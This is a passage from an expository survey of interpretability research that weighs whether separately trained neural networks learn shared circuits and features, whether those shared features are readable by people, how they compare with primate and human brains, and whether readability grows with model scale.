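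But several sets of matrices work for each task, and which ones the networks learned was somewhat arbitrary. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks to combine reorderings of five objects, changing only the random seed. The networks learned different sets of matrices and even different numbers of sets, most often two. They did not always learn the simplest sets.

Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguish two versions of universality. The strong version, that similar training produces the same features and circuits, fails even on these tiny tasks. The weak version, that networks follow common principles but differ in the details, fits their results. If the weak version also holds for large models, researchers could learn the possible circuits for a task in advance, but they would still have to find out which ones a given model uses.

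### Circuits in code models

Large language models are harder to compare because nobody has a complete list of the algorithms they might use. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, avoided part of this problem by using programming languages, whose grammar provides a fixed list of concepts. Wilam compared two code models with about 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, on 58 concepts in Python and 57 in Rust.

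To find the neurons specific to a concept such as the "for" loop, Wilam wrote many pieces of code that contained a loop but otherwise differed, and kept the neurons that were active for all of them. Wilam then removed those that were also active when the word "for" appeared without starting a loop, for example in a comment. The share of the original set that remained measures how much dedicated circuitry the concept has.

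Largely the same concepts had the most dedicated circuitry in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But concept-specific activity peaked in different layers, around 17 to 19 in Qwen and 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, for both languages. The sets of active neurons also grew differently from layer to layer. For six simple Python keywords, Qwen's sets were already large at layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek's were nearly empty until layers 10 to 12.

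Because of the difference in location, a researcher who looked for a concept in the same layer of both models could easily miss it in one. The agreement is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from the keywords. Wilam notes that a concept's share depends on how ambiguous its keyword is, and "for" is equally ambiguous for both models. These "circuits" are also sets of active neurons without the connections between them, so two models could devote equally large sets to loops and still process loops differently. And with only two models, the study cannot show which difference in their training or design caused the results.

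### The same task in three models

Switching off parts of a model gives more direct evidence about computation. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, did this in three language models that use about a billion parameters for each word: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2 had described a circuit for this task made up of several types of attention head. Xu looked for heads of each type in all three models, switched them off by fixing their output at its average, and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points.

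| Heads switched off | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Heads that attend to the right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Heads that attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models have heads of every type, but depend on them differently. Previous-token heads are essential in Pythia, while OLMo and OLMoE perform better without them. As a control, Xu switched off random heads in the same layers. OLMo lost 7 to 10 points on average in this control, so its 32-point loss is clearly meaningful, but its 17-point loss is less clearly so.

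Xu repeated the procedure on three other tasks: naming a later year, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and remembering who lives in which city. No two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same main cause with a similar effect size. This strict definition of a match may make the models look more different than they are. Previous-token heads had the largest or nearly the largest effect in six of the 12.

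A model may also have more than one way to reach an answer. In Pythia, switching off the heads for the right name and the repeated name together lowered accuracy by 53 points and made the model prefer "John". So Pythia also relies on the types of head that matter in the other two models. The three models may have similar mechanisms but rely on them to different degrees. Even so, a researcher who had studied only Pythia would have looked at the wrong heads in the other two.

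### Whether one task has one circuit

These comparisons assume that each model has a single circuit for each task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this within individual models. They wrote variants of four tasks, such as using three people instead of two or the passive voice instead of the active, and automatically found a circuit for each variant. They checked whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Their score is 1 when the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference for the right answer, and 0 when it does no better than a model with the whole circuit disabled.

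In 43 of 136 pairs of task variants, tested across three models, the circuit found on each variant also worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In one task, the model read a list of objects in boxes and had to say what a given box contained. A circuit that Rai and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B using questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

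Rai and colleagues also showed that a successful circuit can contain two separate mechanisms. They ran the same search on a mixture of addition problems and box questions. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, although a circuit found on addition alone scored below zero on boxes. Most of the mixed-task circuit's connections came from the circuits found on each task alone, so the search had simply joined those two circuits.

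The opposite error is also possible, because circuits that look different can do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, as induction heads do, and only the frequency of the words varied. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections but generally worked on each other's words. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits reached at least 99% of their performance. Repeating the search with words of the same frequency also gave different circuits, so the search method causes some of the variation, as it does with SAEs.

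A test might find no difference only because it is insensitive, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed that the transformers used different components for the two rules, and their tests detected this difference. A smaller experiment on grammar (matching "is" or "are" to the subject) gave much the same result as the copying task.

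The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. Rai and colleagues also tested a copying task, where the circuits worked in both directions in all nine pairs. The seven complete failures came from the tasks about names and boxes. Copying may have one mechanism per model, while a task that people describe in one phrase, such as tracking which object is in which box, may have several. Both studies also show that connection diagrams are a poor basis for comparing circuits, and that researchers need to test whether one circuit can do another's job. Neither study moved a circuit from one model to another, so they do not show how much circuits vary between models.

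### High similarity on problems that models get wrong

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) asked whether models with similar representations also reason alike. They tested 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems, 200 each in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. Fourteen of the models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The other two, with 70 and 72 billion, were included to check the effect of scale. They recorded each model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to answer, and compared the models mainly by CKA.

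They first grouped the problems by how many of the 14 smaller models solved them. The models' average similarity was 0.897 on hard problems, which at most four models solved, and 0.830 on easy ones, which at least ten solved. A nearest-neighbour score was also higher on hard problems (0.645 versus 0.584), and so was CKA when they included the two larger models (0.901 versus 0.839).

Usama and Chang regard this as the reverse of what the Platonic representation hypothesis predicts, since models should be most alike where they represent reality well. But the hypothesis is that better models are more alike, and this experiment compares harder and easier problems for the same models, so it does not test Premise 2. The pattern also varies by subject. Similarity was higher on hard problems by 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and only 0.007 for common sense, but it was lower by 0.122 in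 mathematics. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike, but they offer this as a post hoc explanation.

They also suggest why hard problems might make models more similar. The six models they examined spread attention more evenly over the prompt when a problem was hard, which could blur the differences between models. The evidence is a moderate correlation (0.41 to 0.48 in magnitude), which longer problems could also produce because they give attention more words to spread over.

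Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Similarity was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They call the drop a "generation gap" and conclude that models process problems similarly but differ in how they compute answers.

The measurements do not support such a broad conclusion. All come from the last position in the prompt, so they do not cover the text in which a model would work through a problem. The later layers at that position prepare the first token of the answer, and models may differ there because they have different vocabularies or begin their answers differently. The same paper also gives the similarity of "deep layers" as 0.917, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 0.274.

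For the third result, Usama and Chang trained a classifier on one model's activations to predict whether that model would be right, then used it to predict whether another model would be right. It was correct 66% of the time. Removing the relevant directions from the activations changed only 1.5% of answers in a first test and 5.5% in a larger one. They conclude that models share information about correctness but hardly use it. However, always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct 62.9% of the time, so there was little shared information to use. The classifier may also have detected how hard a problem was, and a model has no obvious need for that information when choosing an answer.

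Usama and Chang also found the pattern for hard and easy problems in four models without instruction training, with scores of 0.962 and 0.827, so instruction training did not cause it. (The paper gives the gap as 0.117, but these scores differ by 0.135.) In a more important control, models with random weights were more similar to each other than trained ones were, at 0.864 compared with 0.612, and the nearest-neighbour score showed the same ordering. Models can therefore score high in this experiment without having learned anything. Usama and Chang also did not correct CKA for the chance similarity of wide models, which is large with only about 200 problems in each group.

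The study is good evidence that similarity scores can be high when models fail, and that a high score is not a reliable sign of shared reasoning. It did not trace how any of the models reached an answer, so it is only weak evidence that they reason differently.

### Premise 1 for computation

Premise 1, that separately trained models learn similar representations, extends only partly to how models use them. Simple operations that are useful in many contexts seem to recur, even in models with different components. One example is copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. For tasks that combine several operations, models often have the same kinds of parts but rely on different ones, and the layers that matter in one model can be far from those that matter in another. A circuit found in one model is therefore a good guess about the next, but researchers still have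 to test that guess by intervening on the next model.

Modular addition also helps to separate the possible causes of convergence. Those networks learned only from sums, so their shared family of solutions cannot come from text or pictures made by people. The mathematics of the task and the way networks learn must have favoured that family, though accidents of training still decided which member each network used. The structure of a problem might likewise limit a stronger model to certain kinds of solution, but most problems probably allow many more solutions than modular addition does.

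## Whether the shared features are the ones people can read

Two networks can learn the same concept even if no person has it. Suppose both learn to predict from a photograph whether a dog will fall ill, and develop a direction that combines several hundred faint cues in the dog's coat, eyes and posture. A vet who studies a thousand examples still cannot tell which new photographs will activate that direction.

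Suppose a third network, because of a quirk in its training data, has a feature for photographs with exactly one red object, near the left edge. No other network has this feature, but anyone could name it after seeing a dozen examples and predict when it would be active.

Convergence is not sufficient for readability, as the illness direction shows, or necessary, as the red-object feature shows. Premise 3, that what models share is readable, could still hold for real networks if cases like the illness direction are rare. Researchers can measure how rare they are by selecting shared features without regard to meaning, as the Rosetta neuron study did, and asking people to describe them.

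### Shared dimensions in 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, did this for 162 models that varied widely in design, training task and dataset. They showed every model the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the activations in each model's second-to-last layer. They then looked for shared structure in four steps.

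1. For each model, they calculated the similarity of every two photographs as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the photographs' vectors and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The result is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones.
2. They gave each photograph 50 numbers, none of them negative. They chose the numbers so that multiplying two photographs' numbers entry by entry and adding the results came as close as possible to the similarity from step 1. Each of the 50 positions is called a dimension.
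3. They paired each model's dimensions one to one with those of every other model, and scored each pair by the squared cosine between the two dimensions' values across all the photographs.
4. They corrected the scores for chance by shuffling the photographs, much as Gröger and colleagues did, and averaged each dimension's scores over all the other models. This average is the dimension's universality score, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match in every model.

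An example with two dimensions and three photographs shows what step 2 does: a dog (0.9, 0), a fox (0.8, 0.5) and a fire engine (0, 0.9). The dog and the fox have a similarity of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, all from the first dimension. The fox and the fire engine have a similarity of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, all from the second. The dog and the fire engine have a similarity of 0. A person who saw the photographs with the highest values on each dimension would probably call the first "animal" and the second "red". Because no value is negative, one dimension cannot cancel another, which tends to make each one easier to describe.

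The universality scores of the 8,100 real dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. A score of 1 was unrealistic because even repeated decompositions of the same model agreed at a median of only 0.84. Most models had some dimensions that recurred widely and others that hardly recurred. Networks with random weights scored close to 0, so the shared dimensions come from training.

Mahner and colleagues then asked people online to label 1,059 representative dimensions. For each dimension, participants looked at the 64 photographs with the highest values and said whether they shared a kind of object or a meaning, a visual appearance, both, or neither. Participants chose "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions but only 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped photographs by object or meaning, sometimes together with appearance. Shared dimensions were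 also more readable in three earlier layers.

This is the best evidence for Premise 3, because the researchers selected the shared dimensions with a formula that ignored meaning. But the labeling was a fairly easy test, because participants only had to say whether the photographs had something in common, not predict which new photographs would score high. They also disagreed often, with a typical participant choosing the majority's label 67% of the time.

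The method may also miss the features most likely to be unreadable. It describes each model with 50 broad dimensions, and Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot recover features that models store in superposition. They add that their photographs show everyday objects and that their models do jobs people find useful. A feature like the illness direction would be unlikely to appear under these conditions.

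The readable dimensions are also only part of what a model represents. When the researchers removed dimensions one at a time, removing a model-specific dimension damaged the reconstructed similarities about as much as removing a universal one. So the dimensions that people could not make sense of are a substantial part of each model's layout. Some of them may be accidents of the decomposition, as with unstable SAE features. When the researchers reran the decomposition on the same model, the least stable dimensions agreed at only 0.23.

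### Sharing without growth

More capable models did not have more universal dimensions, as they would if Premise 2 applied to these dimensions. Average universality had a correlation of −0.04 with ImageNet accuracy among the 101 models whose accuracy was known, and of 0.08 with the number of parameters across all 162 models. With samples this large, a true correlation much above 0.25 is unlikely in either case.

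Design and training data also explained little. Convolutional networks, transformers and other designs did not differ significantly when trained on the same ImageNet task. Models trained on a much larger version of ImageNet were no more universal than similar models trained on the standard one. Seven models of one design, trained on different collections of captioned web images, had more similar scores than seven models picked at random.

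Very narrow training did reduce universality. Mahner and colleagues examined 25 networks with the same design and training images, each trained on a single task, such as removing noise or estimating depth. Average universality ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 across task types, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full set of models. Object and scene classification scored highest among these tasks. In a separate comparison, a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, while networks trained on varied objects scored a little over 0.10.

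These results may mean that a model needs reasonably broad training to acquire the shared dimensions, and that further gains in accuracy add no more of them. This interpretation would fit the 2024 experiments of Huh and colleagues, in which many of the dissimilar weak models had learned from unusual synthetic images, but it counts against Premise 2.

In this study, the dimensions that models shared were readable, but they did not become more common with capability. This does not cast doubt on the growth in agreement about nearest neighbours, which survived correction for chance, because two models can place the same things close together and still divide them into different dimensions. But the optimistic argument needs the readable part of what models share to grow, so we cannot combine Premises 2 and 3 to predict that stronger models will be more readable.

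### A test with 377 people

A stricter test is whether people can use what they think they have understood. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained with category labels. DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP were foundation models, general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses.

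Earlier studies showed people images that activate a neuron strongly and images that activate it weakly, then asked which of two new images also activates it strongly. Colin and colleagues found that people can often answer correctly by elimination. When they replaced the strongly activating images with uninformative ones, participants were right 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another, rather than the expected 50%. When the two models' published scores are measured against these baselines, their order reverses.

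Participants in the new test therefore can't answer by eliminating wrong options. The researchers extracted features with SAEs and chose those that mattered most for classifying 559 ImageNet pictures, leaving between 545 and 1,305 features per model. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that activated it strongly, heatmaps showing where in each photograph it was active, and a synthetic image designed to maximise its activation. They then did one of two tasks.

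In the pointing task, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. A click on a spot of average activation scores 50, and a click on the most active spot scores 100. Suppose 60% of a photograph's pixels are below the average activation. A click on a pixel more active than 90% of the others scores 87.5, because 90% is three-quarters of the way from 60% to 100%.

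In the description task, participants briefly described the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. One score measured how closely participants' descriptions agreed in meaning. Another, called plausibility, used a version of CLIP to measure how well a description matched the parts of the photographs that activated the feature. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

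| Model | Learned from | Pointing score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Category labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Category labels | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

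All four foundation models scored below the similarly sized ViT-B on pointing and on both measures of description. DINOv2 came last on pointing and agreement, but people were most confident that they understood its features. This is a reason for caution about any study that relies on participants' own sense of whether images have something in common, including the 162-model study.

The DINOv2 result raises another problem for the optimistic argument. In the 2024 experiments, more capable language models tended to resemble DINOv2 more, but if people have this much trouble reading DINOv2 itself, the resemblance evidently does not make those language models readable.

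The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the foundation models. The researchers selected features by their importance for classifying ImageNet pictures, which is close to what the supervised models learned to do. DINOv2 may have readable features that were left out of the test because they matter for other purposes.

### What predicted readability

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between readability and performance on three tasks: classifying images, dividing them into labelled regions, and telling which parts belong to the same object. They conclude that readability is largely independent of capability, but they tested only six models, which is too few to support this. On the first two tasks, all the correlations were negative, ranging from −0.48 to −0.77, and even −0.77 was not significant. The results are compatible with no relationship or with a fairly strong one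 in which more capable models are harder to read. They make it unlikely that readability rises steeply with performance among models like these.

Two other properties did predict readability. One was locality, or how concentrated a feature's activity is in a small part of the image. It is 0 for a feature that is equally active everywhere and 1 for a feature that is active at a single pixel. Locality correlated at 0.91 with the pointing score and at 0.99 with the plausibility of descriptions. It is easier for people to tell what a feature responds to when it is active only on a dog's ear than when it is weakly active across half the picture. DINOv3's training procedure explicitly encourages local features, and DINOv3 scored almost 9 points higher than DINOv2 on pointing.

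The other predictor of readability was agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass. This agreement correlated with readability at about 0.85 on one dataset, but the correlations on another were weaker and not significant. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as which butterfly species look most alike, did not predict readability. With so few models and so many possible predictors, some of these correlations could be due to chance, and the researchers note that locality and broad agreement may be correlated with each other.

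Still, the result about broad similarities fits the larger study well. In the most universal tenth of Mahner and colleagues' dimensions, about 78% of the variation was between kinds of object, while in the least universal tenth, about 71% was between photographs of the same kind of object. Shared dimensions may therefore be readable largely because dimensions that match familiar categories tend to be both shared and readable. If so, being shared would not make a feature easier to read when it fits no familiar category.

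The human study by Colin and colleagues includes a small test of this idea. They trained a second SAE on each model and identified the features that both SAEs had found. Between 50% and 84% of features recurred, depending on the model, but the recurring features were no easier to locate than the rest. Using only these features changed a model's pointing score by at most 3.3 points, and lowered it in four of the six models. Recurring features were therefore no more readable in this test, although recurrence between two SAEs on one model is not the same as recurrence between models.

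The two studies are compatible. One compares dimensions and finds that the widely shared ones are easier to describe, and the other compares whole models and finds large differences between them. These findings could both be true if models share broad categories that people can read but differ in the details within them. The 50 broad dimensions capture the categories, while an SAE with thousands of features captures more of the detail.

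### Comparisons with brains

If a monkey's visual cortex responds along the same dimensions that networks share, labels cannot fully explain why networks share them, because monkeys have never read captions or learned ImageNet labels.

Mahner and colleagues tested this with recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two macaques, a late stage of visual processing that responds to objects. They fitted weighted sums of each network's dimensions to the recorded activity and tested the fit on other photographs. Networks with more universal dimensions predicted the activity better, with a correlation of 0.74. Within each network, the more universal half of the dimensions also predicted the activity better than the other half.

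Human judgments gave a similar result. People had looked at three objects and picked the odd one out, and a network's universality correlated at 0.76 with how well it predicted their choices. The more universal half of a network's dimensions predicted 42% of choices on average and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. Both links held after the researchers controlled for how closely each network's dimensions followed object categories. Further training to match human similarity judgments made eight of nine models more universal, which suggests that the features networks share overlap with those people perceive.

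Monkeys are an imperfect stand-in for people, however. Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, reports that monkeys can learn many ways of sorting pictures, such as living things versus objects, and apply them to new pictures. They fail on categories that depend on human culture, and they behave more like networks trained on images alone than like people. A match with monkey cortex is good evidence about shape and broad category, but weak evidence about concepts such as a lie or a threat.

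For language, researchers compare models with brain scans of people reading or listening. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 such studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* and concluded that they mostly support the Platonic hypothesis. Several found that larger models predict brain activity better. But when one study compared trained models with untrained ones with the same design and number of dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. A wider model gives the fitting procedure more numbers to work with, which can raise its score much as extra neurons inflate CKA.

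The match may also depend on a small part of each model. In *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied models that process video, sound and text together. They used SAEs to trace the match with human brain activity to a small subset of features. Removing those features worsened predictions of brain activity in all three models they tested.

### Where networks and brains differ

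The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault expects capable networks and brains to converge by default, so he thinks researchers should study where they differ. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) lists several gaps. The most obvious is that networks explain only about half of the variance in the activity of IT neurons, a figure that has barely changed in ten years. Networks with more than about 70% accuracy on ImageNet even tend to explain less of it than weaker ones. More training data keeps making networks' behaviour more like people's, but the match with neurons levels off.

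Models that predict equally well can still differ in other ways. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that hundreds of models predict the responses of visual neurons about equally well. The study used leading models to design images meant to drive a monkey's neuron to each of 11 chosen firing rates, some far beyond its usual range. This test revealed differences between models that ordinary prediction tests had missed.

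Predicting brain activity is also different from understanding it. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes a disagreement among neuroscientists over whether networks that predict brain activity will help explain it. Likewise, matching a brain region does not make a network readable if nobody can read that region.

The most important gap for Premise 3 is in the number of dimensions. Mineault describes how Muzellec and Kar reversed the usual procedure and predicted networks' units from monkeys' neurons. This was harder than predicting neurons from networks, which suggests that networks represent things that the recorded brain areas do not. Many of these extra dimensions may be brittle patterns that help on the training images and fail elsewhere. Networks trained to resist tiny, misleading changes to an image were easier to predict from neurons, which supports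 this explanation.

Networks and brains could share a small core and still have these extra dimensions. Mineault points out that common comparison methods give most weight to the directions with the largest variance, and the extra dimensions each have very little. For example, suppose two networks share 10 directions, each with a variance of 10, and each network also has 1,000 directions of its own, each with a variance of 0.1. Half of each network's variance is then in directions that the other lacks. But CKA squares the variances, so the shared directions contribute 10 × 10² = 1,000 to each network's total and the unshared ones only 1,000 × 0.1² = 10. With enough inputs, the two networks score 1,000/1,010, or about 0.99.

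A decomposition into 50 dimensions has a similar bias because it keeps whatever best reproduces the overall similarities. So even correct labels for those dimensions can leave out many low-variance features, some of which may affect what the network does.

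## Whether readability rises as models grow

The rising part of Olah's curve, where models get easier to read as they approach human level, is based on informal observations. The human study of six vision transformers was too small to test this pattern.

A proper test applies one measure of readability to models of several sizes. Comparing results from different years is not enough, because researchers' tools have changed along with the models. In 2023, OpenAI researchers used language models to explain the neurons of other language models, and found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure. That year, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

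Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and co-wrote *Zoom In*, recalls both results in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of the neurons in a modern language model have one main function. If both estimates are roughly right, larger models, better tools or a looser standard could explain the change.

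### Counting shared neurons at different sizes

Rosetta neurons, which have close counterparts in separately trained models, offer a more consistent comparison. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Amil Dravid and three co-authors counted them in language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters.

1. They took two models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, and ran both on the same 10 million tokens of text. Because the models split text into tokens differently, they averaged each neuron's activations over stretches with the same boundaries in both models.
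2. They calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other.
3. They kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's single best match.
4. They repeated this with larger and larger pairs, and compared the number of matches with the models' average number of neurons.

They did the same for vision models with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, matching image generators with image-recognition models on 50,000 generated pictures.

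In both cases, the number of shared neurons followed a power law, growing in proportion to N^α, where N is the total number of neurons and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Because α was below 1, the number of shared neurons grew more slowly than the total. The table shows what happens when the total grows tenfold.

| Exponent | Growth in shared neurons | Their share of all neurons, relative to before |
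|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32% |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times | 40% |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times | 50% |

Suppose a model has 100,000 neurons and 5,000 of them are shared. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with a million neurons would have about 20,000 shared ones. The number of neurons without a counterpart would grow from 95,000 to about 980,000.

The matching procedure alone does not produce this pattern. Networks with random weights gave few matches and no trend. Trained networks gave the same result when Dravid and colleagues compared their activations at mismatched positions in the text. The power law fits the data very closely, but each curve has only three to six points, so extending the law far beyond 30 billion parameters would be risky.

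### Cleaner shared neurons, and more of the rest

The shared neurons, called Rosetta neurons, also became more selective in larger models. In language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how much a neuron's effect on the output is concentrated on a few words. A neuron that strongly promotes a few related words scores high, and one that slightly affects thousands of words scores near zero. In the Pythia family, the average score of Rosetta neurons rose with model size, while the average for other neurons fell and stayed near zero.

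For vision models, GPT-5.4 looked at the 20 images that activated each neuron most strongly and judged whether they showed one coherent visual feature. As OpenCLIP models grew, the share of neurons that passed this test rose among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others.

Part of this could be a selection effect. If clean neurons are easier to match, and a smaller share of neurons match in larger models, then the average for matched neurons rises even if no neuron gets cleaner. But the average for unmatched neurons should then rise too, because that group would now include some cleaner neurons. It fell instead, so selection alone does not explain the result.

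Larger Pythia models also had more shared neurons that respond mainly to code and mathematics, and fewer that respond mainly to general prose and conversation. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture and amount of text, so extra exposure to code doesn't explain the difference. With more neurons available, larger models seem to develop neurons that respond more selectively to narrower subjects.

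Dravid and colleagues tested the readability of one of these Rosetta neurons, which appeared to detect JavaScript in Pythia-6.9B. They ranked functions from a separate collection of code in several languages by how strongly they activated the neuron, then selected the top ones. As a way of picking out the JavaScript functions, this selection had an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1, a measure that penalises both wrong selections and omissions. A neuron that also responded to JavaScript text but had no counterpart scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06.

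The label "JavaScript" therefore predicted the Rosetta neuron's activity on new material, but this was one neuron, which the researchers had picked for its selectivity.

These results support Olah's rising curve for a minority of neurons, which grows in number but shrinks as a share of all neurons as models get larger. The other neurons become slightly less selective. Some of these neurons may still belong to readable features spread over many neurons, which single-neuron matching can miss.

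### A model of limited space

Dravid and colleagues explain the trends in both number and selectivity with a mathematical model of how a network uses limited space. The model assumes superposition, so the network cannot give every feature its own neuron.

The features are ranked by importance, which is how much each one helps the network make good predictions. The feature at rank r has importance w_r, which falls in proportion to 1/r^β, where β is greater than 1. Each feature also has an isolation score, s_r, which compares how much of the variation in the feature's best neuron comes from that feature with how much comes from others. The score is 0 if every neuron that carries the feature mixes it heavily with others, and high if almost all of one neuron's variation comes from it.

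The network then sets the scores to maximise

Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), with Σ s_r ≤ κN,

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm reflects diminishing returns, since making an already clean neuron cleaner helps less and less. The limit on the right means that the total amount of isolation available grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

At the best allocation, a little extra isolation must be worth the same for every feature that receives any. That value is w_r/(1 + s_r), so 1 + s_r must be proportional to w_r. This gives

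s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features up to a cut-off rank r₀, and 0 for all the others. Adding up the scores gives a total roughly proportional to r₀^β. The cut-off therefore grows in proportion to N^(1/β), and so does the number of features clean enough to match between models.

For example, if β is 2 and a feature needs a score of at least 3 for its neuron to have a match, moving the cut-off from rank 10 to rank 20 takes about four times as many neurons.

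| Rank of feature | Score with cut-off at 10 | Score with cut-off at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 399 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

Quadrupling the number of neurons thus doubles the number of shared features from five to ten and makes the original five much cleaner. The many less important features stay mixed. An observed exponent of 0.6 would correspond to a β of about 1.67.

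The power law is weak evidence for this model, because the model can produce any exponent between 0 and 1 with a suitable β. The growing gap in selectivity is stronger evidence, because it follows from the model for every value of β. But the model assumes that separately trained networks rank features in the same order, so it cannot explain why their rankings match. It also assumes superposition, and if networks do not pack features together in this way, the measured trends still hold but need another explanation.

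### Were the neurons readable all along?

Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons that inspired the idea. The best-known evidence for superposition was a circuit in *Zoom In* that seemed to store a car feature in several dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah found this circuit in 2019, and Cammarata has never seen another like it. Cammarata has since re-examined the circuit and found no neuron in a later layer that recovers the car feature from those dog neurons.

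Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars simply detects a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to design flaws that overloaded the network's later layers, and to weak tools that made the problem look worse. With design improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret, though the network's size and training data stayed the same.

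Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network over a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. A small version might have one neuron that responds to many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for specific kinds.

This is good news for interpreting networks, but it does not support the rising part of Olah's curve. On Olah's account, small networks are hard to read because they rely on confused approximations. Cammarata's small networks instead use coarser concepts that people can still understand, so readability starts high and stays high. So InceptionV1 may have been easier to read than AlexNet because of its design, not because it was more capable.

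If design matters this much, developers can also aim for readability directly. For example, they can force most of a network's weights to zero during training, so that each neuron has only a few connections to trace. This often makes the model perform worse. Because its readability comes from the constraint, such a model would show that people can build readable models, but not that capable models become readable without one.

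### Nine neurons in ten

The estimate of 90% comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. Neurons in this model can have positive or negative activations, which may serve different functions, so Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

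Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to have unrelated functions result from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's function expands step by step during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron's responses look like an arbitrary mixture to someone who doesn't know this history.

The history explains the neuron's responses after the fact, but readability also requires predicting them. Someone who had correctly labelled the neuron "iy" would not have expected it to respond to "do it yourself", and might not foresee the next extension either. A neuron can have one main job with understandable extensions and still surprise a careful reader. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on what counts as a single job and how many weak activations are included, and describes it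 as a rough indication.

This dispute overlaps with Dravid and colleagues' finding that most neurons are not very selective. Their measures may underrate some neurons. A neuron that detects a V shape could look incoherent to a judge who sees only cats and cars, and a neuron with a clear function inside the network need not promote any particular words in the output. They also studied older language models than Cammarata did. Nobody has yet applied both approaches to the same neurons across a range of model sizes. Doing so would help show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures.

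### Testing descriptions of neurons

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more precise tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few of them for each token.
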